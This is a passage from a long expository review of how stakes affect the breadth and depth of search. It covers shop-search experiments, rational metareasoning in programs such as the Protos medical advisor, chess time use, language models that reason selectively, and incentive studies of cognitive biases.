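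Karle and colleagues also calculate how much people lose by searching this way, assuming it is a mistake and not a preference. With γ = 1 and a search cost of 0.15, the loss is 9 percent of the possible gains from search in the $2–$4 range and 23 percent in the $14–$28 range. With γ = 0.4, close to the students' value, the loss never exceeds about 4 percent. These figures rely on the same assumption about the unit of currency, but a rougher calculation avoids it. In the highest range, an online worker with a search cost of $0.16 should have ended up about $11.90 better off after allowing for the time spent, while the average worker who searched ended up about $8.50 better off. In the lowest range the amounts are about $1.20 and $0.90, so the loss grew from about 30 cents in the lowest range to more than $3 in the highest.

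### Other explanations

Typing codes may become more tiresome as it goes on, and this rising cost would slow the growth in search. This is more plausible for the students than for the online workers, who typed few codes at any stakes. But only about 5 percent of the students took a break of two minutes or more, although they had days to finish. Karle and colleagues also calculate from the students' behavior that, if rising costs were the whole explanation, the cost of typing a code would have gone from €0.25 after about 5 minutes of searching to €0.58 after about 13. At that rate it would reach €2.60 after an hour, or €156 an hour for the kind of data entry that student assistants in Innsbruck do for about €13.50 an hour.

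Extending a straight line through two averages is weak evidence on its own. Düll and colleagues tested the idea more directly by paying some online workers an extra 4, 8 or 12 cents for each code they typed. From the number of codes typed at each rate, they estimated that typing a code did not become more burdensome as workers typed more of them. They did not run this test on students, so the students who searched most may still have tired somewhat.

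Another possible search cost is a one-time cost of starting. Byrne and de Roos (2022) found in *Start-up Search Costs* that a temporary jump in the incentive to compare gasoline prices led to a permanent increase in price comparison, as one would expect if people face such a cost. It could keep people from starting when the stakes are low, but in the shop experiment the share who started was about the same in every price range. It should not affect when people stop, because anyone already searching has already incurred it.

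Because some participants may have misunderstood the task, Karle and colleagues asked two further groups to work out the bonus for buying at a certain price. About 74 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers and 85 percent of the Prolific participants answered correctly, and leaving out the others hardly changed the results. This is only partly reassuring, because the question tested whether people knew how savings turned into pay, but not whether they could judge how much another visit would probably save. Misjudging that amount would also lead people to stop too soon.

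The extra dollars may also have mattered less to people who had already saved a good deal. This is hard to believe of the online workers with the longest hours, at least 31 a week on Mechanical Turk. In the highest range, one more code would have taken about a minute and a half and saved them $1.55 on average, around eight times what they usually earned in that time. They still visited only 3.6 shops on average.

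Participants who saw a single price range had nothing to compare it with, so Karle and colleagues asked two more groups to shop for two products at once, one priced at $2–$4 and the other at $14–$28. The Mechanical Turk workers averaged 1.2 visits for the cheap product and 2.2 for the expensive one, and the Prolific participants averaged 2.5 and 5.4. These increases, by factors of 1.8 and 2.2, are closer to the predicted 2.6. People may therefore respond more to the stakes when they see high and low stakes together. But the median was one visit for both products in both groups, and the increase among Prolific participants came largely from a few people who visited almost every shop selling the expensive product.

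### What identical shops leave out

The possible savings never exceeded €28, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people search for very large prizes. It also gave participants a complete list of shops, so they never had to think of any themselves.

The shops were interchangeable until a participant visited them, so there were no unlikely shops to try sooner when the stakes were higher. A wider search meant only more draws from the same range of prices, whereas a real shopper might also consider other kinds of means, such as haggling, buying secondhand or waiting for a sale.

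Düll and colleagues found that people searched longer when low prices were rarer. With prices always ranging from $3 to $6, Mechanical Turk workers averaged about 20 shop visits when most prices were high and about 14 when most were low, whether or not the instructions described the odds. However, workers in the same series of experiments did not search longer when good prices were worth five times as much.

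## Deciding how long to think when delay is costly

Participants in the shop experiment had four days to finish, so waiting did them almost no harm. In an emergency, though, a patient may get worse while the doctor thinks. When delay endangers the outcome, higher stakes increase both the harm and the benefit of searching longer. Computer scientists study this problem as part of *rational metareasoning*, which treats each step of thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

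### Putting a price on a step of thinking

In 1968, Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed that an agent could choose its calculations by how much each would probably improve its decision. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, developed the idea into a formula for programs that play games. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. In symbols,

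value of computation = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost,

where b stands for the agent's beliefs now, b′ for its beliefs after the step, and U(a | b) for the expected value of action a under beliefs b. Each maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over the possible results of the step. The agent should think while some step has a positive value and then take the action that looks best.

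Apart from the cost, this is the value of information, with a calculation in place of an observation, so it grows in proportion to the stakes, as before. But the formula treats each step as if it were the last. A step may also be useful because it makes later steps worthwhile, and the agent has to plan its thinking as a whole to take that into account.

Hay and colleagues describe such planning as a decision process in which the agent moves between states of belief. In each state it can either run a computation, which reduces its payoff by c and leads to a new state, or stop and act. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. Each simulation she runs gives a rough estimate of the danger to one city. Her state is her current estimate for every city. She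 has to choose which city to simulate next and when to stop and give the order.

Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal agent runs, on average, no more computations than the *value of perfect information* (the expected gain from learning everything relevant at once) divided by c. If c stays fixed, this limit rises in proportion to the stakes. The limit applies only to the average. One favorable simulation and one unfavorable one can leave the agent with exactly the beliefs it started with, and it should then continue, since it can't recover what it has already spent. An unlucky agent can therefore spend more on computation than the decision is worth without making a mistake.

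### Why agents have to approximate

To plan its thinking optimally, an agent would first have to solve a problem at least as hard as the one it is thinking about. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. Working out the best moment to stop planning takes more computation than the planning itself. The rover would then have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. It would also need to know how its planning would progress, which it might be able to learn only by finishing the plan.

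The number of possible states is another obstacle. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. A full plan for its thinking has to cover every partly finished line of thought, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of options and rounds. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources the agent uses for such planning are no longer available for the problem itself.

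Most programs therefore use the one-step formula, even though it can miss steps that are useful only in combination, like the pair of simulations in the first section. Hay and colleagues prove that when each computation has a fixed cost, the one-step rule may stop too soon but never continues when the ideal agent would stop. Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used it to beat a program with a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

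The approximation is least reliable when a lot is at stake. Callaway and colleagues simulated an agent that gained 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one, and could first gather evidence, with a fixed deduction for each piece. When the deduction was 0.1, the one-step formula gave the true value of gathering evidence. When it was 0.001, the best estimate also relied heavily on the value of perfect information. Dividing the deduction by a hundred is equivalent to multiplying the stakes by a hundred, so an agent that looks one step ahead falls further short of the ideal as its stakes rise. A program that learned to combine the two measures earned 20 percent more on average than the one-step rule.

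### A patient who cannot wait

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied these ideas to a computer program that advises doctors. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately, since delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If the problem is milder, a ventilator could do harm, because doctors may struggle to wean her off it and she could catch pneumonia in the meantime. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above p*, the threshold at which using the ventilator and not using it have equal expected value.

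The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. Calculating it exactly takes a long time, so the program starts with a wide range and narrows it. On the researchers' computer, the width of the range halved about every 36 seconds. Further narrowing is useful only if it might move the program's estimate across p*, and the longer the program takes, the less a patient who needs the ventilator benefits from it. The program should therefore make its recommendation as soon as the expected benefit of more computation no longer exceeds the expected harm from delay.

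Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, tested a system called Protos that works this way. They measured the harm from delay in *micromorts* (one-in-a-million chances of death). Rutledge, an emergency physician, judged what risk of instant, painless death a person should accept to be rid of the emergency. This risk grows the longer treatment is delayed, and the increase is the harm from the delay.

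In one respiratory case, Protos computed for 20 seconds before recommending against the more dangerous treatment. When the researchers reduced the harm from delay, it computed for 40 seconds, and by then it had proved that further computation could not change the recommendation. Another patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, which could mean heart failure or a shortage of blood. The first is treated by removing fluid and the second by adding it, so the wrong treatment could kill. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which raised the rate at which the correct treatment lost value from 0.1 to 0.8 percent per second. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

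The more critical patient therefore got about a quarter as much computation. The researchers had changed how quickly delay did harm, while the patient's life was at stake in both versions. If they had made every outcome ten times as important and changed nothing else, Protos would have computed for just as long. The only drawback of computing that it counts is harm to the patient, so the benefit of thinking and the harm from delay would both have been ten times larger. Protos also compares the same two treatments however long it runs, so extra time deepens its search by giving it a more precise probability but adds no new means.

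Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which Protos computed for longer because delay was more harmful. As a treatment loses value, the threshold p* rises, and the program's range of probabilities can shift with it, so the right choice stays unclear for longer. Horvitz and Rutledge also found that the one-step rule can make an agent think for too long when delay is harmful. In some cases, each further step looked worthwhile when Protos considered it, yet the expected outcome kept getting worse.

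### How costs of delay limit the effect of the stakes

Most searches have both kinds of cost: a fixed amount for each step, such as a fee or some effort, and a loss from delay that is larger when more is at stake. Suppose each step costs c plus a share d of the stakes S. If the next step would raise the probability of success by g, it is worth gS, so the agent should take it when gS > c + dS. Dividing by S gives

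g > c/S + d.

Higher stakes reduce c/S toward zero but don't change d. Suppose successive steps raise the probability of success by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625, with c = 5 and d = 0.01. At S = 100, a step must add more than 0.06, so the agent takes one step. At S = 1,000, it must add more than 0.015, so the agent takes three. The fourth step becomes worthwhile when S passes 2,000. The fifth step is never worthwhile, because it adds 0.00625 while the delay alone takes away 0.01.

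The last column of the table shows what the agent would do if delay were free and the gains went on halving.

| Stakes (S) | Gain a further step must exceed | Steps worth taking | Steps worth taking if delay were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 4 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0.01005 | 4 | 11 |

Thinking therefore rises with the stakes and then levels off. The exact ceiling depends on these particular gains, but the limit that Hay and colleagues proved implies that there is always a ceiling. If perfect information would add a share v of the stakes, an ideal agent takes at most vS/(c + dS) steps on average, which is always less than v/d. With v = 0.2 and d = 0.01, the average can't exceed 20 steps, however high the stakes.

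Emergencies often raise S and d together. At S = 10,000 and d = 0.03, only two steps are worthwhile, compared with three for a calmer decision at S = 1,000 and d = 0.01. The first decision gets less thought despite its higher stakes because it is more urgent.

The ceiling applies to steps that the agent takes one after another. An agent that examines several means at once still incurs c for each, but suffers the delay only once. With S = 1,000 and d = 0.01 for each round of examination, an agent would lose 10 to delay if it examined twelve means together and up to 120 if it examined them in turn. So when a decision is both important and urgent, an agent with enough helpers may do best to examine many means in few rounds.

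### Chess players and their clocks

Chess players face a version of this problem at every move, since each has a clock and loses if it runs out. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games people played on the website Lichess in 2019. The games had 11 time limits, from one minute per player to 30 minutes plus 20 seconds for each move.

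The researchers used a strong chess program, Stockfish, to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. They compared the move that looked best one move ahead with the move that looked best after a much deeper search. The benefit of thinking was the difference in the player's chance of winning between these two moves. In one position, looking one move ahead suggests capturing a pawn with the queen, which lets the opponent force checkmate, while a deeper search finds a queen move that prevents it. In many other positions both searches lead to the same move, so the benefit is zero.

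At every time limit, players took longer over positions where thinking was more beneficial. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Each further increase in the benefit added less time. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit only somewhat more closely than weaker players did. Within individual games, the correlation between time and benefit was weak at every skill level, roughly 0.07 to 0.2.

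Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look promising and their true values are uncertain. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even when the move that looked best at first turned out to be the best, players thought longer if they had good reason to doubt it.

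To measure how using time harms a player's chances, Russek and colleagues compared how often people won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Using twice as much time did more than twice the harm, and the harm was greater when the clock was low. A player who responded correctly to this harm would think longer in positions where thinking helped more, but the time spent would rise less than in proportion to the benefit. The actual players followed this pattern, but they moved slowest in the middle of their time, when they should have sped up steadily as it ran down. The researchers also note that in many tasks people respond more slowly when there are more options or harder ones, which could produce a similar curve even if players weren't weighing the harm of using time.

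The study measures the benefit of thinking, which is related to the stakes but not the same. Thinking about a position can be highly beneficial because a mistake there would be disastrous or because a quick look is likely to mislead, and the measure combines the two. The study did not vary what a win was worth, and the theory predicts that doing so would make little difference to how players divide their time. The main drawback of thinking about one move is a lower chance of winning later in the same game. A larger prize multiplies that loss and the benefit of a better move equally, as it would for Protos. A player should think longer for a larger prize only because of drawbacks that don't grow with the prize, such as the effort of concentrating. The thinking times also don't show whether players considered more moves or looked further ahead along the same ones.

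### Language models that reason selectively

A *language model* is a program that generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Many such models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token takes money and time. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train three small models to reason only where it helps. For each training question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning, and the researchers scored each chain as

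log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ log(length).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on the best-scoring chain for each question and then repeated the process.

The trained models wrote 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens than models using two other methods, with similar accuracy. They saved the most on easy questions, defined as those one of the models could answer without reasoning. Mistral 7B averaged 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones. When its training instead rewarded correct answers without penalizing length, it averaged 149 on hard questions and 98 on easy ones.

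These models adapt to difficulty but cannot adapt to stakes, because γ is the same for every question. An error about a school science fact counts as much as an error about a drug dose would. The researchers could make the stakes matter by multiplying the first two terms by the value of a correct answer, or equivalently by dividing γ by that value.

Later work has the same gap. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) measured how long six models reasoned about content-moderation dilemmas, and varied their difficulty. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), models chose their own level of reasoning before starting a task. They were instructed to pick the lowest level that would still solve it, given that longer thinking takes more money and time. The instructions left out how much a solution was worth, although this should decide whether a small improvement in the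 odds justifies the extra time and money.

In practice, the user usually makes that judgment by setting how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, GLM-5.3 solves 31.4 percent of the tasks in a coding benchmark at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5 percent at maximum effort, using about 75,000. The maximum setting therefore uses about 800,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved. Ignoring the extra delay, it makes sense if a solved task is worth more than those tokens cost. GLM-5.3 uses the maximum setting by default.

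The delay from longer thinking can matter far more than its price. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), raising a model's effort from low to high increased the average cost of a decision from $0.00055 to $0.00075, while the share of answers that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8 to 91.1 percent. If a late answer is useless, high effort is worthwhile only when it makes an on-time answer about 10 percent more likely to be right. The extra $0.0002 is negligible for any decision worth more than a few cents, so raising the stakes further would hardly change the improvement needed.

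More reasoning can also make answers worse, and then no stakes would justify it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that heavier reasoning was associated with worse results on complex questions about what people believe. When the experiment capped reasoning length, the best cap varied by model and test. One model did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens on one test and 1,000 on another.

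Researchers have varied the importance of a question without measuring how much the model reasons. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) compared low-stakes prompts, such as those about buying a laptop, with high-stakes ones, such as those about quitting a stable job. It identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes the two. Adding this pattern while the model answered a low-stakes prompt produced more disclaimers and words like "carefully", and subtracting it during a high-stakes one produced more direct advice. A more cautious tone doesn't show that the model examined more options. The earlier question-asking experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of stakes.

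Even if higher stakes led a model to reason for longer, the extra reasoning might not widen its search. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) discuss earlier findings that models tend to commit early to one line of reasoning and seldom recover if it is poor, which lowers accuracy by about 20 percent. They suggest that a model should assess the task and choose a strategy before it begins, but they have not tested this.

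## Choosing among apricot suppliers: more effort need not mean many more options

High stakes may justify more effort without justifying a much wider search, because an agent can also use the extra effort to examine the same means more closely. Most means take more than one look to judge, but in Weitzman's problem and the shop experiment, one look revealed everything about a box or a shop, so a second look would have added nothing.

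In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) worked out how an agent should divide a fixed amount of effort among options. An agent with very little effort available should spread it over as many options as possible. As the available effort increases, the agent should examine more options, but their number should grow much more slowly than the effort.

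### Dividing a fixed number of samples

In the model, an agent faces many options, each with its own unknown probability of success. The agent knows how common high and low probabilities are, but at first it can't tell the options apart. It has C samples, each of which tests one option once, and it must assign them all before it sees any results. It then sees which tests succeeded and picks the option with the highest estimated probability of success.

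Suppose that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An option that succeeds in n of its L samples then has an estimated probability of (n + 1)/(L + 2). If the agent samples M options L times each, so that M × L = C, the option it picks has an average success probability of

1 − (1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M) / ((L + 1)^M (L + 2)).

The table gives the results for three budgets.

| Samples (C) | Each option once | Two options only | Best even split |
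|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.611 | 0.646 (4 options, once each) |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.639 | 0.716 (5 options, twice each) |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.869 (10 options, 10 times each) |

With five samples or fewer, the agent should use each one on a different option. With more samples, the best number of options is roughly the square root of the number of samples. An agent with 100 samples should therefore examine about 10 options, and an agent with 10,000 samples about 100. The number of options examined rises tenfold but falls from 10 percent to 1 percent of the options the agent could have sampled.

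### Why breadth and depth grow together

The agent can do badly because it left out the best options or because its estimates of the options it sampled are too rough. If it could learn the exact success probabilities of M options, the highest would average M/(M + 1), which is 2/3 for two options and 10/11 for ten. But even an option that succeeds in all L of its samples has an estimated success probability of only (L + 1)/(L + 2), which is 2/3 after one sample and 11/12 after ten.

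An agent that samples a hundred options once each can't expect to do better than 2/3, because about fifty of them will succeed and it has no way to choose between them. Sampling two options fifty times each has the same limit, because neither is likely to be excellent. To do better, the agent has to increase M and L together. Since their product is C, each grows roughly as the square root of C.

When the agent has sampled only a few options, the main risk is that none of them succeeds. Each new option halves that risk, and after five it is 1 in 32. A sixth would reduce it very little, so the agent does better to start distinguishing between the options that succeed.

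This turning point depends on how common good options are. If the average success probability is 0.25, five options sampled once each will all fail 24 percent of the time, and the agent should keep to one sample per option until it has about ten samples. If the average is 0.75, most options succeed on the first test, so one success does little to distinguish an option from the others, and the agent should begin repeating tests once it has more than three samples. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that above these points, the best number of options grows with the number of samples, C, approximately as C^0.64 when the average is 0.25 and C^0.49 when it is 0.75. An agent should therefore put more of any extra effort into testing more options when its problem is hard and few means work.

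The square-root rule does not hold in every model. In *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2022) let the agent divide its time as finely as it liked instead of in whole samples. With very little time, the agent should always examine exactly five options. With a lot of time, the best number grows roughly as the cube root of capacity if all values within a range are equally likely. It grows faster if the values follow a bell curve, because a bell curve has no upper limit and one more option might always be far better than the rest. Under their bell-curve formula, the best number rises from about 11 to about 30 when capacity increases from 25 to 100. In every case they tested, the best number of options grew less than in proportion to capacity.

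All these results assume that the options look alike at the start. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that the agent should sample fewer options if it already knows that some are better than others.

### The apricot experiment

Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022), in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, tested how people divide their effort. They recruited 126 people online to play a game about buying apricots. In each round, players received some coins and could spend each on one apricot from any supplier. Some players had 10 suppliers and between 2 and 10 coins, while others had 32 suppliers and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 coins. Players learned which apricots were good only after spending every coin. They then bought 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had sampled, and tried to collect as many good ones as possible over the whole game. Players earned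 €8 an hour, and the top scorers received bonuses of up to €20.

Suppliers differed in their share of good apricots. The average share was 25 percent in a poor environment, 50 percent in a neutral one and 75 percent in a rich one. The instructions told players whether most suppliers had a low, average or high share, but gave no figures.

With two or three coins, players sampled almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With 32 coins, they sampled only about 13, or roughly 0.4 per coin. Vidal and colleagues summarized this with the curve M = C^a, where M is the number of suppliers and C the number of coins. An exponent a of 1 would mean a new supplier for every coin, and 0.5 would give the square-root rule. The players' exponent was close to 0.75.

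| Environment | Best exponent | Players' exponent | Shortfall in good apricots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.877 | 0.795 | 8.7% |
| Neutral | 0.732 | 0.705 | 2.6% |
| Rich | 0.612 | 0.688 | 2.4% |

The best exponents are above 0.5 because the experiment included very small budgets, for which the best plan is to sample each supplier once. A single curve fitted to both small and large budgets will be steeper than the square-root rule. So the players' exponent of 0.75 isn't evidence against that rule, and it may overstate how fast their breadth would grow beyond 32 coins.

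Players sampled more broadly in the poor environment, as they should, but they adjusted too little. They sampled too few suppliers when good apricots were rare and too many when good apricots were common. Their exponents in the neutral and rich environments did not reliably differ. Vidal and colleagues suggest that players underestimated how extreme the poor and rich environments were. Players moved closer to the best strategy in both of these environments with practice.

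The last column of the table covers only rounds in which the best plan was to sample some suppliers more than once. Across the three environments, the shortfall in these rounds averaged 3.5 percent. Vidal and colleagues found that players tended to give each chosen supplier the same number of coins, which probably explains part of the shortfall. The best plan is often slightly uneven, because unequal numbers of samples help to break ties. Little of the shortfall can have come from the final purchase, since players picked the best of their sampled suppliers in 96 percent of all rounds.

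People can come close to the maximum with only a rough idea of the best number of options, so such small losses don't show that they are good at judging how widely to search. In the model with 100 samples, an agent that examines the best number of options, 10, has an average success probability of 0.869. Examining 5 lowers this to 0.817, a loss of 6 percent, and examining 20 lowers it to 0.853, a loss of 2 percent.

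Chess offers a looser comparison. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite estimates that players imagine about 100 moves before choosing one, including 6 to 12 possible next moves and their continuations. The square-root rule implies 10 next moves. But chess players can dismiss many moves at a glance, while the agent in the model can't tell its options apart until it samples them. The estimates also cover only one level of effort, so they can't show how breadth would change if players thought for longer.

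### From higher stakes to a wider search

Suppose higher stakes lead an agent to take 100 samples instead of 25. If all success probabilities are equally likely, it should sample about 10 options 10 times each, rather than about 5 options 5 times each. Its effort quadruples, but the number of options only doubles because it also samples each one twice as often. The average success probability of the option it picks rises from 0.776 to 0.869.

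If the agent instead followed the apricot players' exponent of 0.75, it would go from about 11 options to about 32, or 2.8 times as many, and each option would get about 1.4 times as many samples.

For a large budget of C samples, the gap between the agent's success probability and certainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√C. If each sample has a fixed cost, the best number of samples then grows as the stakes to the power 2/3, and the best number of options grows only as their cube root. Stakes eight times as high would therefore justify four times as many samples but only twice as many options. Higher stakes broaden the search most when the agent starts with almost no search. If they raise its budget from two samples to five, all three extra samples should go to new options.

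A similar choice arises when a language model writes several solutions to a problem and then checks them. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solve competition mathematics problems. A version of the same model, trained to check solutions, scored each solution several times, and the one with the highest average score became the answer. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the amount of computation. With four times as much computation, it was best to generate about 2.2 times as many solutions and check each one about 1.7 times as often.

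With small budgets, the model did better when it skipped the checks, wrote more solutions and took the most common answer. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match the best result of this simpler method. As in the apricot game, examining each option in depth was worthwhile only when the total effort was large enough. However, several solutions may use the same approach, so there may be fewer distinct means than solutions.

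### Choosing the budget and learning along the way

The apricot experiment varied how much players could search but not how much they stood to gain. The researchers set the number of coins, and players could neither keep unspent coins nor buy more. The results therefore show how people divide a fixed amount of effort, but not whether they would put in more effort if the stakes were higher.

Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, let players make part of this choice. Forty people received between 20 and 80 coins to cover 10 or 20 purchases, and decided how many to spend on each. The players' exponents were 0.95 in a poor environment and 0.76 in a rich one, not reliably different from the best values of 0.99 and 0.73. For a given number of coins spent on a purchase, the number of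 suppliers they sampled did not depend on how generous the budget was. But the total was fixed and leftover coins were worthless, so players never had to decide whether more searching was worth paying for.

Real agents can also change course as results come in. Moreno-Bote and colleagues studied a version of their model in which the agent samples in waves. It first samples many options once each, then in each later wave returns only to those with the most successes so far. This agent examines more options than one that commits all its samples in advance, because it can drop the failures after a single test. With a large budget, it should still ignore most of the available options. The square-root rule, which uses no feedback, earned within 9 percent of the best plan of this kind. The comparison does not cover agents that can stop early, since the agent had to fix the size of every wave at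 the start.

The experiment in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) allowed both kinds of freedom and varied the stakes. Each of 2,368 people chose repeatedly among six gambles, whose payoffs depended on which of four outcomes occurred. Participants knew the probability of each outcome but had to click to reveal each payoff. In most versions of the task, they paid a fee for every click and could stop whenever they liked. At high stakes, the payoffs varied more widely, but the fees stayed the same.

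Higher stakes led people to click slightly more often and to spread their clicks more evenly over the gambles. People also became more likely to check the most probable outcome for several gambles and then examine the promising ones further. The extra effort went into both breadth and depth, though people still made 3.8 fewer clicks on average than the best strategy the researchers could compute. With only six gambles, people couldn't broaden their search much, so the experiment can't show how far higher stakes would widen a search among dozens of options.

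## Large prizes and serious threats: more effort without wider search

The prizes in the experiments so far were small, and people might search more widely when the outcome matters more to them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large prizes improve reasoning among 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They offered some students 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $130) for a correct answer, which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Those students spent about 40 percent longer on each question than students who could win a hundredth as much, but gave hardly any more correct answers.

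### A month's income for a correct answer

The researchers chose four kinds of questions that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. The first kind tests whether people allow for how rare something is. In one example, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. The question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. Of every 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and test positive, and 95 test positive without having it, so the answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8 percent. Most people give a much higher figure.

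In the Wason selection task, students saw four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claimed that every card with an even number on one side was green on the other, and students had to turn over only the cards that could test this claim. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card. People often turn over the green card, although nothing on its other side could disprove the claim.

The third kind has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. The fourth kind tests *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students used their phone number and year of birth to produce a number near 20 or near 80. They then said whether light takes more or fewer than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated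 the actual time.

Each student answered two questions of one kind without a bonus and then two of another kind for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 shillings. The researchers assigned the size of the bonus at random, then picked one of the last two answers at random and paid the bonus if that answer was correct. They also posed the cancer and card problems in a more familiar form. In the familiar version of the card problem, students had to decide which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

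| Task | Seconds per question: small bonus | Seconds per question: large bonus | Correct: small bonus | Correct: large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, familiar | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, familiar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the bat-and-ball questions was too large to attribute to chance. For the abstract versions of the other problems, the results rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. For the familiar versions, they do not rule out improvements of up to 18 points for rare events and 14 for the cards. In the anchoring task, students took 24 percent longer with the large bonus, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much. With either bonus, those who started from a number near 80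 gave estimates about 30 higher than those who started near 20.

The small bonus had almost no effect on how long students thought, compared with no bonus. The large one had less effect than experts expected. Enke and colleagues showed the unpaid results to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students and asked them to predict the results with each bonus. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the small bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one. They also overestimated how much longer students would think. More than half of their predictions about performance fell outside the range supported by the data, and 90 percent of those were too high.

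### Thinking longer within one approach

A student who assumes the cancer question is about the test's accuracy will start from 80 percent. With more time, the student can reread the question, check the arithmetic and perhaps subtract something for false alarms, but none of this leads to the necessary comparison between the number of healthy women who test positive and the number of sick women who do. The bat-and-ball question is easier to correct because a quick check exposes the mistake. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the two together cost 120.

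Enke and colleagues draw the same contrast, suggesting that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which extra effort does not easily produce.

A new approach to a question is like an unexamined means. It is worth nothing to someone who sees no chance that it would change their answer, however high the stakes. The students were confident in their answers, averaging 6.2 on a confidence scale from 0 to 7 for the card and bat-and-ball questions and 5.3 for the questions about rare events. Their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. They may have been too sure of their answers to look for others, or they may have realized that the extra effort wasn't helping.

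Even so, they probably stopped too soon. For each extra minute students spent on a question, their chance of answering correctly was about one percentage point higher. If the extra time caused that increase, each minute was worth an average of 65 shillings to a student with the large bonus, since each answer had an even chance of counting. That is 3,900 shillings an hour, about a third of the median monthly income. Yet no student used all 100 minutes allowed for the session. This calculation is rough, because students who took longer may have differed in other ways, and each additional minute would presumably help less than the last.

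The experiment measured success and effort, in the form of time, but not how many approaches students considered. Their mistakes give only indirect evidence of that. The large bonus made students less likely to give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball questions, but no less likely to choose the usual wrong cards or to repeat the irrelevant number as their estimate. These results would fit with most students keeping to their first approach, though some may have tried others and returned to it.

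### Arousal and attention

High stakes might also narrow a search by making other means harder to notice. In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) reviewed experiments on animals and people and concluded that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues they use. A cue is any information that could guide behavior. According to this *cue-utilization hypothesis*, an aroused individual keeps using the cues that are central to a task and drops the peripheral ones. Dropping them improves performance if they are distractions and harms it if the task depends on them.

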